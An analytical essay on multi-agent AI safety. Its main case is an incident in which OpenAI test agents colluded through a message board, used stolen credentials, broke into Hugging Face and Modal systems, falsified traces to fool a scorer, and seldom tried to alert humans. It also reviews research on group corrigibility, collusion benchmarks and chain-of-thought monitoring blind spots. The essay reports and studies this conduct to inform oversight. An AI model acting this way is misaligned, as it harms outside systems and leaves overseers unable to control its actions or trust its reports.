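More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase of the attack joined in. A few refused, including one that recognised another agent's uploads as malicious and stayed away. Another kept using stolen credentials but would not restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. OpenAI quotes agents that called the attack "clearly unethical" and left, and reports that some took destructive action to stop others from moving private data.

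The investigators also searched all of the roughly 1,300 traces for agents that thought about warning a human. They found between three and six, fewer than one in 200, and none of them contacted one. One decided that reporting exposed credentials was not its task. Another wrote "We can notify? No user", and these test runs did in fact have no human user. Some raised the alarm on the message board instead.

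The agents had no obvious person to tell, which is a partial excuse because being unable to find a contact is different from deciding to keep quiet. OpenAI could have given them a way to report problems. But these agents went to great lengths to find things they wanted, and none of them looked for a way to reach a person. In Anthropic's experiment with three agents rewriting the same program, by contrast, agents that made peace often asked for a human to step in. Those agents ran on a different model and could point to a simple mix-up that was not their fault.

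Refusing had little effect without a report, because hundreds of other agents could do the work.

Agents also tried to falsify their own traces. At least 96 of the traces, about 7%, contain tool results that an agent had altered. All the alterations investigators found were small, obvious tests. The agents said they were trying to fool the automated scorer, and they rarely wrote about hiding anything from people. A false trace still misleads the people who read it, whatever the agent's motive.

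The outsiders found altered results in the traces that OpenAI gave them, but OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both accounts can be right only if those logs are separate from the traces the outsiders read.

### What OpenAI's staff saw

People at OpenAI noticed parts of this while it was happening:

| Date | What staff saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
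| Late May | An agent using the message board, and agents on the internet without permission | The warning did not reach the leaders who handled the July outage |
| 27 June | A security alert, which responders traced to agents using the board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | The outage, and evidence that someone had taken administrator control of the service | OpenAI rebuilt the service and restarted the tests two days later |
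| 17 July | Hugging Face's public announcement of a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Staff began stopping the tests and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

On 27 June, the important decision did reach a person, who could have stopped the test and chose not to. If the on-call staff did not know what colleagues had seen in May, they would have thought the board was peculiar to that test, when agents had been doing this for six weeks.

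In July, staff treated the incident as a security problem. They closed the weakness the agents had used and removed the exposed credentials. The leaders did not yet understand that agents had been working together, so they had no reason to ask whether the agents would start again.

OpenAI's technical report says that some early signals "could have" led to a faster response, while its shorter account says they "should have". The stronger wording seems fair, because responders had identified the message board eleven days before the agents built its replacement.

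### What caused it?

OpenAI's first explanation is that agents kept working on tasks that seemed impossible. Before the incident, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the board.

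This is strong evidence about which agents looked for help. It does not explain why they were willing to break into another company to get it, because an agent with an impossible task can also stop and say that the task is impossible.

OpenAI's second explanation, that training had sometimes rewarded cheating, helps fill this gap. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing it. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and got a high reward. In another, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but its tools offered no way to set the time. It took control of the machine, changed the time and was also rewarded. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that this kind of behaviour had become more common as training went on.

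The third explanation is that the models picked up a habit from multi-agent training. OpenAI trains them to share work among several agents through an official tool, and it believes they carried the habit over to tasks where the tool was switched off. In the same kind of review, the overall rate of unauthorised messages stayed about the same during training, but the more serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

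The research model had also trained during the weeks when the first board existed. Erasing the board in July removed the messages but not anything the model had learned from them. Even so, the agent that started the main July board seems to have worked out the idea for itself, step by step, without knowing that other agents had set up a smaller board about five hours earlier. Its behavior looks more like a general readiness to find partners than a memory of a particular board.

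The way OpenAI ran the test may have mattered just as much as these three explanations, which all concern the models. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI left out the standing instructions, filters and monitoring it uses for customers. When it later tested how often a model attacks systems outside its task during ExploitGym, adding the instructions and software from ChatGPT could reduce the rate by a factor of more than 100.

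OpenAI calls some of these experiments preliminary, and a rate for single agents may not hold for a group. A hundredfold drop would leave 7 attackers instead of 700, and 7 might never have found a way in. But a single agent found the credentials and posted them for everyone else. Monitoring could also have stopped the attack, and OpenAI says its current system would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in.

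It is also unclear how much the board changed the agents that found it. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to discover the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and only about 1,200 used the board. The finding that over 90% joined the attack therefore applies to agents that had already begun to misbehave. An ordinary agent might have been much more likely to refuse or to tell someone.

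Anderson still thinks the group made its members behave worse, and there is evidence for this. Agents gave their peers' behaviour as a reason to continue, and one agent dropped its objection in response to "GO". The share of agents taking part also jumped from about 20% to over 90% once an agent had confirmed a way into Hugging Face's files. But more agents may have joined because the attack suddenly looked likely to work. To distinguish between these explanations, someone would have to show such a board to agents that had not gone looking for it.

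Working as a group made the agents more capable. Wijk and colleagues judge that the agents reached several results that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a very long run. By contrast, Anderson cites an Anthropic test in which a coordinated group found about as many software weaknesses as separate agents that did the same amount of processing. In the OpenAI incident, though, agents could build on each other's work. One agent's discovery became available to hundreds of others within hours, and PHASEONE[big] could continue from its predecessor's notes.

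### Two related cases

*OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) describes a 4 September report by Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen about the German message board that Clark also mentions. The board was a public wiki where the agents pooled their work for weeks. TechSpot dates the posts from 11 May to 2 July, so they began a day before the first note in OpenAI's timeline. If the researchers are right that these agents were only looking up information under time pressure, neither hacking tasks nor ExploitGym's impossible tasks can fully explain the coordination.

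The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found coordination in its own hacking test, mainly among agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. It also describes how one agent left public offers of help and accounts that later agents found and used. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press for its approval, but the project's human maintainer refused to approve it.

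## Can agents that each obey people form a group that does not?

When an agent on OpenAI's message board ran low on budget, it passed its notes to a new agent and the work continued. Work can continue in a similar way when a person deliberately stops an agent, even if the agent obeys at once.

Suppose the hospital runs four copies of the doctor agent, which take orders from a shared queue. If an agent goes silent for a minute, the queue software treats it as crashed and gives its order to another agent, so that a fault doesn't delay anyone's medicine. A clinician sees agent 1 amending an order that she wants to think about, and tells it to stop. It stops, but a minute later agent 2 picks up the order. She stops agent 2, and agent 3 takes over. She could stop all four, but that would delay every other patient's order.

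Someone who tested the agents one at a time would find that each obeys every stop command. In the group, each agent still obeys, but stopping it does not stop its task, because the queue treats a stopped agent like a crashed one.

A safety property *composes* if a group has it whenever every member has it. An agent is corrigible if it accepts correction from the people responsible for it, including being stopped or changed. In this example, corrigibility does not compose. Anderson gives a real case involving a different property, the refusal of harmful requests. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group called GTG-1002 had split a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks, which separate Claude agents carried out.

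Hammond, Chan and colleagues raised the general worry earlier that year in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. They sort failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and list "emergent agency" among seven risk factors. They warn that groups could develop "dangerous capabilities or goals that cannot be ascribed to any individual". Such capabilities are easier to demonstrate than such goals, since OpenAI's agents probably did things together that none could have done alone. What it would mean for a group to have its own goal is much less clear. Lewis Hammond also co-wrote the two theoretical papers discussed below, so they develop the report's worry but aren't independent support for it.

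### An off switch for one agent

The queue makes the clinician's oversight ineffective even though no agent aims to avoid her. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) studies agents that would each choose to ask a person when alone, but not when they are together.

They build on a game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017. An agent can act without asking, wait for a person's decision, or switch itself off. If the action goes ahead, the agent and the person both receive its value *u*, which the person knows but the agent can only guess. Otherwise both receive 0. The agent counts as corrigible if it expects at least as much from waiting as from either other option.

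Suppose the agent thinks an action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10. Acting is worth 0 on average, and switching off is also worth 0. Waiting for a person to decide is worth 5 on average if the person always decides correctly, because they allow the action if it is good and block it if it is bad. An uncertain agent therefore has a reason to ask before acting.

The agent has less reason to wait for approval if it is confident and the person makes mistakes. Suppose the agent thinks an action has an 80% chance of being worth +10 and a 20% chance of being worth −10, and a blocked action is worth 0. Acting without approval is then worth 6 on average. If the person approves 70% of good actions and 30% of bad ones, waiting is worth 5, so the agent acts.

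In the paper, the person approves with probability

e^(*u*/β) / (e^(*u*/β) + 1),

where a larger β means more mistakes. With β = 1, the person approves an action worth −1 about 27% of the time. If the agent's guess about *u* follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the agent is corrigible exactly when

|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β).

When σ and β both equal 1, it waits if μ is between −0.5 and 0.5, acts if μ is higher, and switches itself off if μ is lower.

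*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a post about a closely related model, argues that even this result for one agent can fail after small changes to three assumptions: that the game is played once, that the person is rational, and that asking has no downside.

### Two agents and one manager

Now suppose a marketing manager has two agents, each in charge of one advertising campaign. Each agent can launch its campaign without the manager's approval, ask the manager first, or scrap the campaign. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40/60, so the firm earns 0.4*u*₁ + 0.6*u*₂. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48. As before, σ = β = 1.

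The table shows what the two agents expect, with agent 1's figure first:

| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 acts** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 switches off** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If the other agent is off, each prefers to wait, by 0.49 to 0.48. Both are therefore individually corrigible.

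But suppose both are waiting. Agent 1 expects 0.39 from waiting and 0.41 from acting, so it acts. Agent 2 now expects 0.03 from waiting and 0.10 from acting, so it acts too. Agent 1 now expects only −0.10, but it would expect −0.18 if it went back to waiting. Neither agent can do better by changing only its own choice, so this is a Nash equilibrium, the only one in the table. Both agents expect less here than if they had both asked and waited.

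Agent 1 acts without asking the manager because, if asked, the manager could choose to run only the other campaign, which agent 1 expects to lose money. Agent 2 reasons the same way.

Agrawal and colleagues call a group corrigible if it meets two conditions. First, it must be a Nash equilibrium for every agent to wait. Second, in every Nash equilibrium where no agent chooses at random, waiting must be at least as good for each agent as any other option. The group of advertising agents meets neither condition.

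This definition also counts it as a failure when an agent switches itself off without asking. When each agent rates both campaigns equally, the paper's plot of outcomes shows no equilibrium in which any agent acts without approval. The only failures in that case are agents scrapping their own campaigns, which is not what people usually fear from an AI system that escapes control.

### What the result depends on

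The agents stay corrigible if their payoffs are added together. Suppose both campaigns together earn *u*₁ + *u*₂, and agent 2 acts. If agent 1 also acts, it expects E[*u*₁] + E[*u*₂], where E means the expected value. If it waits, it expects E[*u*₂] plus what waiting would be worth if it were alone. Both options include E[*u*₂], so agent 1 faces the same choice as it would alone, and it waits. Agrawal and colleagues prove that with additive payoffs, a group of any size is corrigible exactly when each member is.

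In other cases, what matters is how much agent 1 adds to the total, given that agent 2 acts. In the advertising example this is

*z* = (0.4*u*₁ + 0.6*u*₂) − *u*₂ = 0.4*u*₁ − 0.4*u*₂.

Agent 1 expects *z* to be 0.38, with a variance of 0.32. Putting these values into the condition for a single agent gives a limit of 0.16, so agent 1 is well outside the range in which it would wait. The campaign looks better to agent 1 than it did when agent 1 was alone, because it now also takes money away from a campaign that agent 1 expects to fail.

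Repeating the calculation shows that both agents acting remains an equilibrium whenever each expects its own campaign to earn between 0.3 and 0.5 and the other's to lose the same amount. The result therefore does not depend on choosing 0.48, a value just under the limit of 0.5.

The paper calls the additive case "knife-edge" because any departure from it can break the guarantee. If running both campaigns brings a fixed bonus of 0.15, an agent with μ = 0.4 behaves as if μ were 0.55 and acts, but an agent with μ = 0.2 still waits. A small departure affects only agents that were already close to acting alone, so the paper's suggested design goal of making payoffs roughly additive could still help a good deal.

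The result depends on the manager making mistakes. If the manager always chose the best available option, waiting would be at least as good as acting, whatever the other agent did. Agrawal and colleagues show this for agents that know the payoffs, and the same inequalities hold for agents that are unsure of them. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) reaches a related conclusion in a game between a defending agent and an attacker. The defender usually asks a person for instructions more often when it is less sure which game it is playing, but it never asks a person who always gives the wrong instruction.

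Rivalry can produce the same failure without any mistakes. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues give an informal example of two countries whose AI systems detect the same cyber threat. If both systems consult their governments, each country gets a payoff of 6. If both act without consulting, each gets 3. If only one acts, its country gets 4 and the other gets 2. Each system should therefore do what it expects the other to do, which makes both consulting and both acting stable outcomes.

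The formal analysis covers two agents that choose simultaneously, cannot talk, and know each other's beliefs. It also assumes that they weigh expected payoffs, and Agrawal and colleagues did not test whether language models behave this way. Most importantly for approval rules, "acting" in this game means overriding the manager's off switch. If the hospital's dispensing software rejects every unsigned order, the pharmacy agent cannot act without asking, even if it would prefer to.

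### Organisations of agents compared with one agent

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), mostly at Anthropic, gave the same task to one language model agent and to an organisation of agents running on the same model. They measured ethical behaviour, so we cannot infer from their results whether a group would resist being stopped.

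Ten of the twelve tasks were for a consultancy in which managers, specialists and interns emailed each other and then produced a proposal for a client. The researchers based each task on a case where a US agency had punished a company. The single agent received the same list of roles and had to imagine the discussion. Seven models scored each proposal, once for business value and once for ethics, on a scale from 1 to 7 based on the published principles that Anthropic trains Claude to follow.

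In one task, a bank wanted more profit from lending and mentioned that poor and minority customers brought in the most. A single agent refused to target them and proposed fairer loans. An organisation of agents proposed concentrating on areas with household incomes below $45,000 and planned to document the policy in case regulators objected. The single agent scored 7 for ethics and 2 for business, while the organisation scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business.

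With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher for ethics on average than groups. Single agents refused more often, and refusals get high scores, but the gap was still 2.27 points without them. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their source also preferred the single agents' work, by 0.72 to 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only one person rated each proposal, and none was an ethics expert, but their ratings make it unlikely that the gap arose only because the scoring models give cautious wording higher scores.

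The other two tasks were software projects, which the researchers could score by running the code. One was a news recommendation system, where false stories attracted more views. The other decided, on a limited budget, which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Organisations did worse on ethics in both, building systems that recommended more false stories and missed more sepsis cases.

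A newer model closed most of the gap, but not everywhere. The figures below are the organisation's ethics score minus the single agent's, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Task | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.48 | −0.05 |
| News recommendations | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.15 | −0.01 |

In the consultancy, the organisations' lead in business value also shrank, from 0.55 to 0.06. The two GPT models that Shen and colleagues tested showed no consistent gap, though one of them had trouble even formatting its emails. All the models date from 2025 and are no longer current. Shen and colleagues revised the paper's title from organisations "are" less aligned to "can be" less aligned, which fits the evidence better.

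### Why the organisations did worse

The transcripts suggest that ethical concerns got lost when agents divided up the work. Agents with broad roles raised concerns, while those assigned a narrow job, such as financial projections, did it without raising any. In one news run, one agent wrote documentation that said the system would minimise misinformation, but another wrote code that put the articles with the highest misinformation scores first. False stories made up 88% of the recommendations, compared with 20% in a single agent's run and a target of under 5%. This may have been a programming mistake, but an agent that had written both parts would have been more likely to notice it.

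Reviewers didn't reliably help. In another news run, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague approved it, even though it had written a more balanced method itself. In the consultancy, agents ignored emails from colleagues who raised ethical concerns, and then stopped writing to those colleagues.

A group can nevertheless be safer than its members. Suppose an agent working alone has a 40% chance of objecting to a harmful plan and so stopping it. Five such agents, objecting independently, would stop the plan 92% of the time (1 − 0.6⁵) if one objection is enough. If the others can carry on without the objectors, all five must object to stop it, which happens 1% of the time (0.4⁵). The consultancy and OpenAI's message board were both closer to the second arrangement. On the message board, a few agents declined to take part and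 the attack went ahead.

For copies that always object to the same things, both figures are 40%. Shen and colleagues tried 90 versions of the consultancy, with 3 to 16 agents and various reporting lines, and found that structure made little difference to the gap. But their variations changed who could email whom, and they describe none that let an objector stop the proposal.

### When is a group one agent?

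An organisation can behave this way without having a goal. Anderson distinguishes two explanations for a group that behaves worse than its members would alone. Either contact with the group makes each member worse, or the group is itself an agent with worse goals. Shen's transcripts mostly fit a simpler explanation, that nobody was responsible for the whole.

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes a test for the second explanation: whether treating the group as one agent with a goal predicts what it does, including what it would do if circumstances changed. The test does not require members to share intentions or have thoughts about each other, as philosophers have often required of group agents.

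The test compares two models of the same system. The detailed model includes every member and what each responds to, while the simple model has one decision-maker with one goal. A translation links them, so that a change in the detailed model, such as a new reward, corresponds to a change in the simple one. The simple model passes if, for every change *y* that the translation covers,

P(outcomes in the detailed model after *y*, translated) = P(outcomes in the simple model after the translated *y*).

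A common machine learning design called actor–critic passes this test. The critic learns to predict how much reward each action will bring, and the actor picks the action with the highest prediction. Neither pursues the reward itself, since the critic aims only for accuracy and the actor only for a high prediction. But if an action's true reward changes, the critic's best prediction changes with it, and so does the actor's choice, so the pair behaves like a single agent pursuing the reward.

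Agents that share a goal do not always act as a single agent would. Suppose two agents each earn 1 if both choose A, 2 if both choose B, and nothing if their choices differ. They can get stuck on A, because neither gains by switching alone. A single agent controlling both choices would always pick B, so modeling the pair as one agent gives the wrong prediction when they are stuck on A.

One can describe anything as an agent that is indifferent to everything, so the test must also rule out such empty answers. Jørgensen and colleagues look for agents whose way of choosing changes when their situation does. They prove that, under certain conditions on the translation, a group cannot be an agent in this stronger sense if its members' policies are all fixed. In the accidental version of the prescription example, both agents follow fixed rules however the hospital scores them, so the pair would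 not qualify. In the tacit version, the agents adapt to their scores, so the pair might qualify.

Treating a group as a single agent can also work only partially. In a simulation with five countries and 1,000 citizens, each country chose how much to pollute. Researchers changed how much individual citizens wanted to pollute, then tried to predict the results by treating each country as one agent. When the median vote decided, this cut the error by 89% compared with assuming that nothing had changed. When a randomly chosen citizen decided, it made the predictions 9% worse. Such a country still has a goal at any given moment, because it does what the chosen citizen wants, but the goal changes with each draw and so doesn't help with prediction.

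### Does a group's goal add anything?

A sceptic can object that the critic and the actor already explain everything the pair does, so "the pair wants reward" adds nothing new. The sceptic is right that it adds no new cause. Jørgensen and colleagues do not claim that a group goal acts on the members as an extra force, and any group that passes their test can also be described completely in terms of its members.

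Describing the group as one agent can still reveal an incentive that a person would miss by approving each member separately. A standard method for finding an agent's incentives suggests that neither the actor nor the critic, analyzed separately, has a reason to manipulate its surroundings. When the same method is applied to the pair as one agent, it shows that they do, because changing the surroundings can bring more reward.

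Anderson also predicts that rogue groups will tend to have more ambitious goals than their members, because an agent with an ambitious goal is more likely to need help and therefore to start a group. Anderson admits that OpenAI's agents are mixed evidence for this. They looked for partners when they were stuck, but the group's goal was never more ambitious than passing a test.

To apply the formal test to those agents, an investigator would need a list of the relevant decisions, a proposed goal, and a way to see how the group's behaviour changes when its circumstances change. The investigator could, for example, tell the agents that the scorer checks only the flags and then run them again. If the group's goal was to pass, it should then submit the flags it had and leave Hugging Face alone. Jørgensen and colleagues used small mathematical models and simulated voters in their tests, and they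 discuss language models only as a future application.

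## Can collusion be seen in what agents do and say?

The test that Jørgensen and colleagues propose requires changing the agents' circumstances and running them again. A hospital usually has only records of what its agents did and wrote. Those records can show quite reliably that an approval was missing, but they are much weaker evidence of collusion.

### Testing the rule on joined traces

The simplest check needs no AI. A program collects every event about one patient from the clinician's, the doctor agent's and the pharmacy agent's logs, sorts the events by time, and checks them against the hospital's rule. For each dispense(*o*), it looks for an earlier sign(*o*) with the same order number and version. In the prescription trace it finds dispense(order 2) but no sign(order 2), so it raises an alert.

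One log records the signature and another records the release of a different order, so each looks fine when read separately. OpenAI drew a similar lesson about security from the Hugging Face break-in, where agents combined weaknesses and permissions into routes that "may not be apparent when individual weaknesses are assessed separately".

How to join the logs depends on the rule being checked. Joining by order number is enough for the signature rule. A limit on a patient's total daily dose requires joining by patient, because two properly signed orders can together exceed it. For payments, the program might join by invoice to detect cases where two agents each pay half of a 9,000-euro bill and each payment is below the 5,000 euros that require a manager's approval.

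The check also depends on good records:

| What the records need | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| The same order number and version in every system | The program may match a release to the signature on an earlier version |
| A link from each amended order to the one it replaced | The alert shows an unsigned order but not where it came from |
| The person or agent behind each event | A signature that an agent entered counts as a clinician's |
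| A shared clock or running number | A signature may appear to come after the release, or before it when it really came after |
| Every signature | The program raises a false alarm |
| Every release | The program misses a breach |

The last gap is the most dangerous because a missing release, unlike a missing signature, produces no alert for a person to look into, so nobody notices it. The hospital therefore needs a second source of data on releases, such as a count of the tablets that left the stockroom.

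Wijk and colleagues had to join traces afterwards, without most of these aids. They reconstructed the timestamps, and some of the agents' communication was missing from their data. The agents had also chosen their own names. Until their third visit, the investigators thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a large project, but it was the name of the agent organising much of the work. A hospital can avoid such confusion by assigning names and order numbers itself before the agents start.

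A rule check gives the same alert whether agents break a rule by accident or through collusion. That is often good enough for approval, since order 2 needs a signature either way. But the check covers only written rules. If three agents divide a day's work, and two of them privately arrange to leave the third with the worst job, every step may be within those rules.

### Colosseum's measures

*Colosseum*, which a team led from the University of Massachusetts Amherst released in February 2026, measures this kind of collusion by its effect on a shared task. The team describes the task as a distributed constraint optimisation problem, which has four parts:

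- a set of agents,
- a set of decisions, each belonging to one agent,
- a list of options for each decision, and
- scoring functions *f*₁ to *f*ₖ, each of which depends on some of the decisions.

The agents should together choose the plan *x* that makes the total *F*(*x*) = *f*₁(*x*) + … + *f*ₖ(*x*) as large as possible.

The team used three such tasks. In the first, agents for software engineers divide up tickets (small pieces of work). The score goes up for finished and urgent tickets, and down for costly ones and for two agents taking the same ticket. In the second, agents for hospital departments schedule patients while another agent, the provisioner, moves scarce supplies around. In the third, agents schedule meetings. The agents exchange messages for several rounds before committing to their choices.

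This setup is much simpler than real office work, but because the score is explicit, an auditor can calculate what would have happened if one agent had chosen differently, without running the agents again.

In a small example, agents A, B and C each choose one of four jobs. The table shows how many points each would earn. If two agents choose the same job, neither earns anything.

| | Job 1 | Job 2 | Job 3 | Job 4 |
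|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 9 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| **B** | 5 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| **C** | 10 | 4 | 5 | 2 |

The best plan gives job 2 to A, job 3 to B and job 1 to C, for a total of 24. Suppose A and B privately agree to take their favourites, jobs 1 and 2, and let C believe that job 3 is also taken. C then takes job 4, and the total falls to 9 + 7 + 2 = 18.

*Overall regret* is the best possible total minus the actual total, which here is 24 − 18 = 6. Colosseum usually reports it as a share of the range between the worst and best possible totals. The worst possible total here is 0, so the share is 6/24, or 0.25.

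An *agent's regret* is how much more it could have earned by changing only its own choice:

δᵢ = (agent *i*'s best reward, with the others' choices fixed) − (agent *i*'s actual reward).

A and B have no regret. C could have taken job 3 for 5 points instead of job 4 for 2, so its regret is 3.

*Coalition advantage* is the average regret of the agents outside the coalition minus the average regret of those inside it. Here it is 3 − 0 = 3.

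Coalition advantage can be 0 even when a coalition has taken the best jobs. Suppose C notices that job 3 is free and takes it. The total is now 21, and no agent can do better by changing only its own choice, so every agent's regret is 0 and so is the coalition advantage. But A and B together have 16 points instead of the 14 they would get under the best plan, and C has 5 instead of 10. The overall regret of 3 shows that the team did worse than it could have, but not who gained.

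Honest agents may not find the best plan either. Colosseum therefore compares a suspect run with runs under the same conditions but without the suspected cause. If honest agents averaged 22 points in the example, the coalition's first scheme lowered the team's score by 4 points, not 6.

### A model that judges the conversation

Colosseum also uses a language model, GPT-5.4, to rate the agents' messages from 0 to 5 under three sets of instructions. The first is for judging whether collusion occurred, the second whether agents tried to influence decisions in other channels, and the third whether they planned to persuade, deceive or manipulate others. The judge score is the average of the three ratings.

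To see whether these ratings are sensible, three people rated the same 36 conversations without knowing which condition each came from. The team then compared both the model and each person with the consensus of the other two people, on a measure where 1 means perfect agreement about the ranking:

| What the judge rates | The model's agreement with people | One person's agreement with the others |
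|---|---|---|
| Whether collusion occurred | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Influence on other channels | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| Persuasion or deception | 0.57 | 0.53 |

The team found no statistically clear difference between the model and a person on any of the three. But with only 36 conversations, the gap in the middle row could well be real. The people also agreed with each other least about deception, so part of the difficulty comes from the question itself.

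### What nineteen models did with a private channel

In the main experiment, the team gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel. The pair's instructions described only the shared task and did not suggest colluding. In a second version, the instructions also told the pair to maximise their own combined reward. The team ran both versions on nineteen models and compared them with runs where all messages were public.

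| Compared with runs without the channel | Private channel only | Channel and instruction to favour the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a higher coalition advantage | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose judge score rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The team concludes in its abstract that most models tend to collude when they get a private channel. The evidence is weaker than that suggests. If the channel had no effect on actions, each model's collusion would be about as likely to rise as to fall, and 11 or more of the 19 models would show a rise about a third of the time.

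The paper's appendix has a better test, which pairs each run with a matching run without the channel. With the channel, the judge score was 0.51 points higher on average (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). Coalition advantage was 0.31 higher, but the interval runs from −0.52 to 1.19, so there may have been no effect. The private channel reliably changed what agents wrote to each other, but the experiment did not show that it changed what they did across the models as a whole.

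GPT-4.1 mini may be an exception. The team ran it 50 times instead of 10, and its coalition advantage rose by 2.18, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30. The team picked this model because it had already shown a large effect, so the result needs repeating. Larger models tended to show less of this behaviour in their actions than smaller ones.

### When words and actions disagree

GPT-4.1 mini's judge score rose by only 0.13 points, so someone reading its messages would have seen little change. Conversely, some agents planned to collude in their messages but then mostly chose ordinary actions, which the team calls "collusion on paper". Kimi K2 agents did this when instructed to favour the pair. Letting them choose first hardly helped, because they did not take the better options available.

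Across the nineteen models, those whose messages were more suspicious did not tend to have a larger coalition advantage. The correlation was −0.24, and the interval, from −0.63 to 0.24, is wide but rules out a strong positive link.

Part of the disagreement may come from writing style. The team noticed that judge scores did not rise for agents on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which were terse, but did rise for agents on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wrote more and were more inclined to coordinate. A judge that gives wordier agents higher scores would make some models look worse than they are.

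The team's overall result alone can also mislead. In the hospital task, pairs told to favour themselves usually gained an advantage if one was the provisioner, yet the hospital's overall regret stayed at the level of honest runs. Pairs of ordinary department agents were much less successful. A real hospital should therefore keep a closer watch on the agents that control supplies, even when patients are moving through on time.

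Reading private messages can still help. In another test, a model read the private channel and reported any coalition on the public board. Across 40 pairs of runs, this monitoring cut the average coalition advantage from 3.80 to 0.42. The agents in this test had instructions to favour their pair, so their messages contained plenty of evidence for the monitor to find.

The biggest practical limit is that Colosseum assumes the auditor already knows which agents might form the coalition. Six agents can form 15 pairs and 57 groups of two or more. The 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board could form 719,400 pairs. An auditor who calculates the advantage of every pair will find many high values by chance, so the auditor needs some other reason to suspect a particular group, such as a private channel that only its members use.

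A hospital would also have to define *F*. Points for tickets are easy to write down, but there is no agreed number for how much it matters that a clinician considered a change of dose.

### Reading the chain of thought

A monitor, usually another language model, can read an agent's chain of thought as well as its messages. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* describes this as analysing the reasoning steps agents generate while pursuing a task. The monitor in OpenAI's system also reads tool actions and sequences of activity, and looks for signs of deception, cheating, sabotage and attempts to get around safeguards.

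An agent's reasoning can reveal what its actions don't. When an OpenAI agent took a peer's "GO" for permission, its commands would have looked the same if the permission had been real, and only its chain of thought showed the difference. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that monitoring only actions and final outputs works far less well than monitoring the chain of thought. It rates most leading reasoning models as "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so", and finds that longer reasoning is easier to monitor.

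OpenAI already had monitors of this kind on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents before the Hugging Face incident, but not on the tests where the incident happened. OpenAI later checked and found that its current system would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face.

That is encouraging, but OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at catching this type of behaviour, so they should do well on it. A fairer test would use coordination that looks different and that the monitors' developers have not seen. The result also needs a false alarm rate, because a monitor that alerts staff to everything would have caught the incident too.

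An alarm "more than a day" before the Hugging Face breach could still have come after an earlier break-in. By OpenAI's timeline, the first message on the July board came about 60 hours before the first breach of Hugging Face's systems. Between the two, on 9 July, agents broke into software that a customer was running at Modal, another cloud company.

Someone also has to act on the alarm, and on 27 June on-call staff let the test continue. OpenAI now expects staff who get the most serious alerts to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a good change because staff no longer need to fully understand a strange situation before they stop it.

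Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three outside investigators, said the AI analysis of the agents' traces was often wrong or missed key details. Fortune (2026) cites this as a reason to doubt chain-of-thought monitoring as a defence, but a monitor only has to notice that something is wrong, whereas the investigators had to work out who did what and why across more than a thousand long traces. Such errors matter more after a monitor has flagged a problem, when a person has half an hour to decide how to respond and relies on a model's summary of what happened.

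Another problem with detecting collusion is that a monitor that reads one agent's reasoning at a time can miss the same things as a person who reads one log at a time. In the accidental version of the prescription example, the doctor agent might reason that the order has the mark and the pharmacy is short of stock, and the pharmacy agent might reason that the order has the mark. Neither chain of thought contains anything suspicious. In the tacit version, the doctor agent may be following old notes about what pharmacy accepts. The monitor would need both agents' reasoning about the same order, along with the hospital's rule.

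Chain-of-thought monitoring may also become less useful. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studies two warning signs, a model's ability to reason without writing anything down and its ability to control what it writes. Better base models and some design changes improve the first ability. Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and training on text written by other models can increase the second. The team calls these imperfect indicators but expects models to become harder to monitor in this way as they become more intelligent. Basing a hospital's approval rule on the chain of thought is therefore risky, whereas a check for a signature would work equally well on a model that writes no reasoning.

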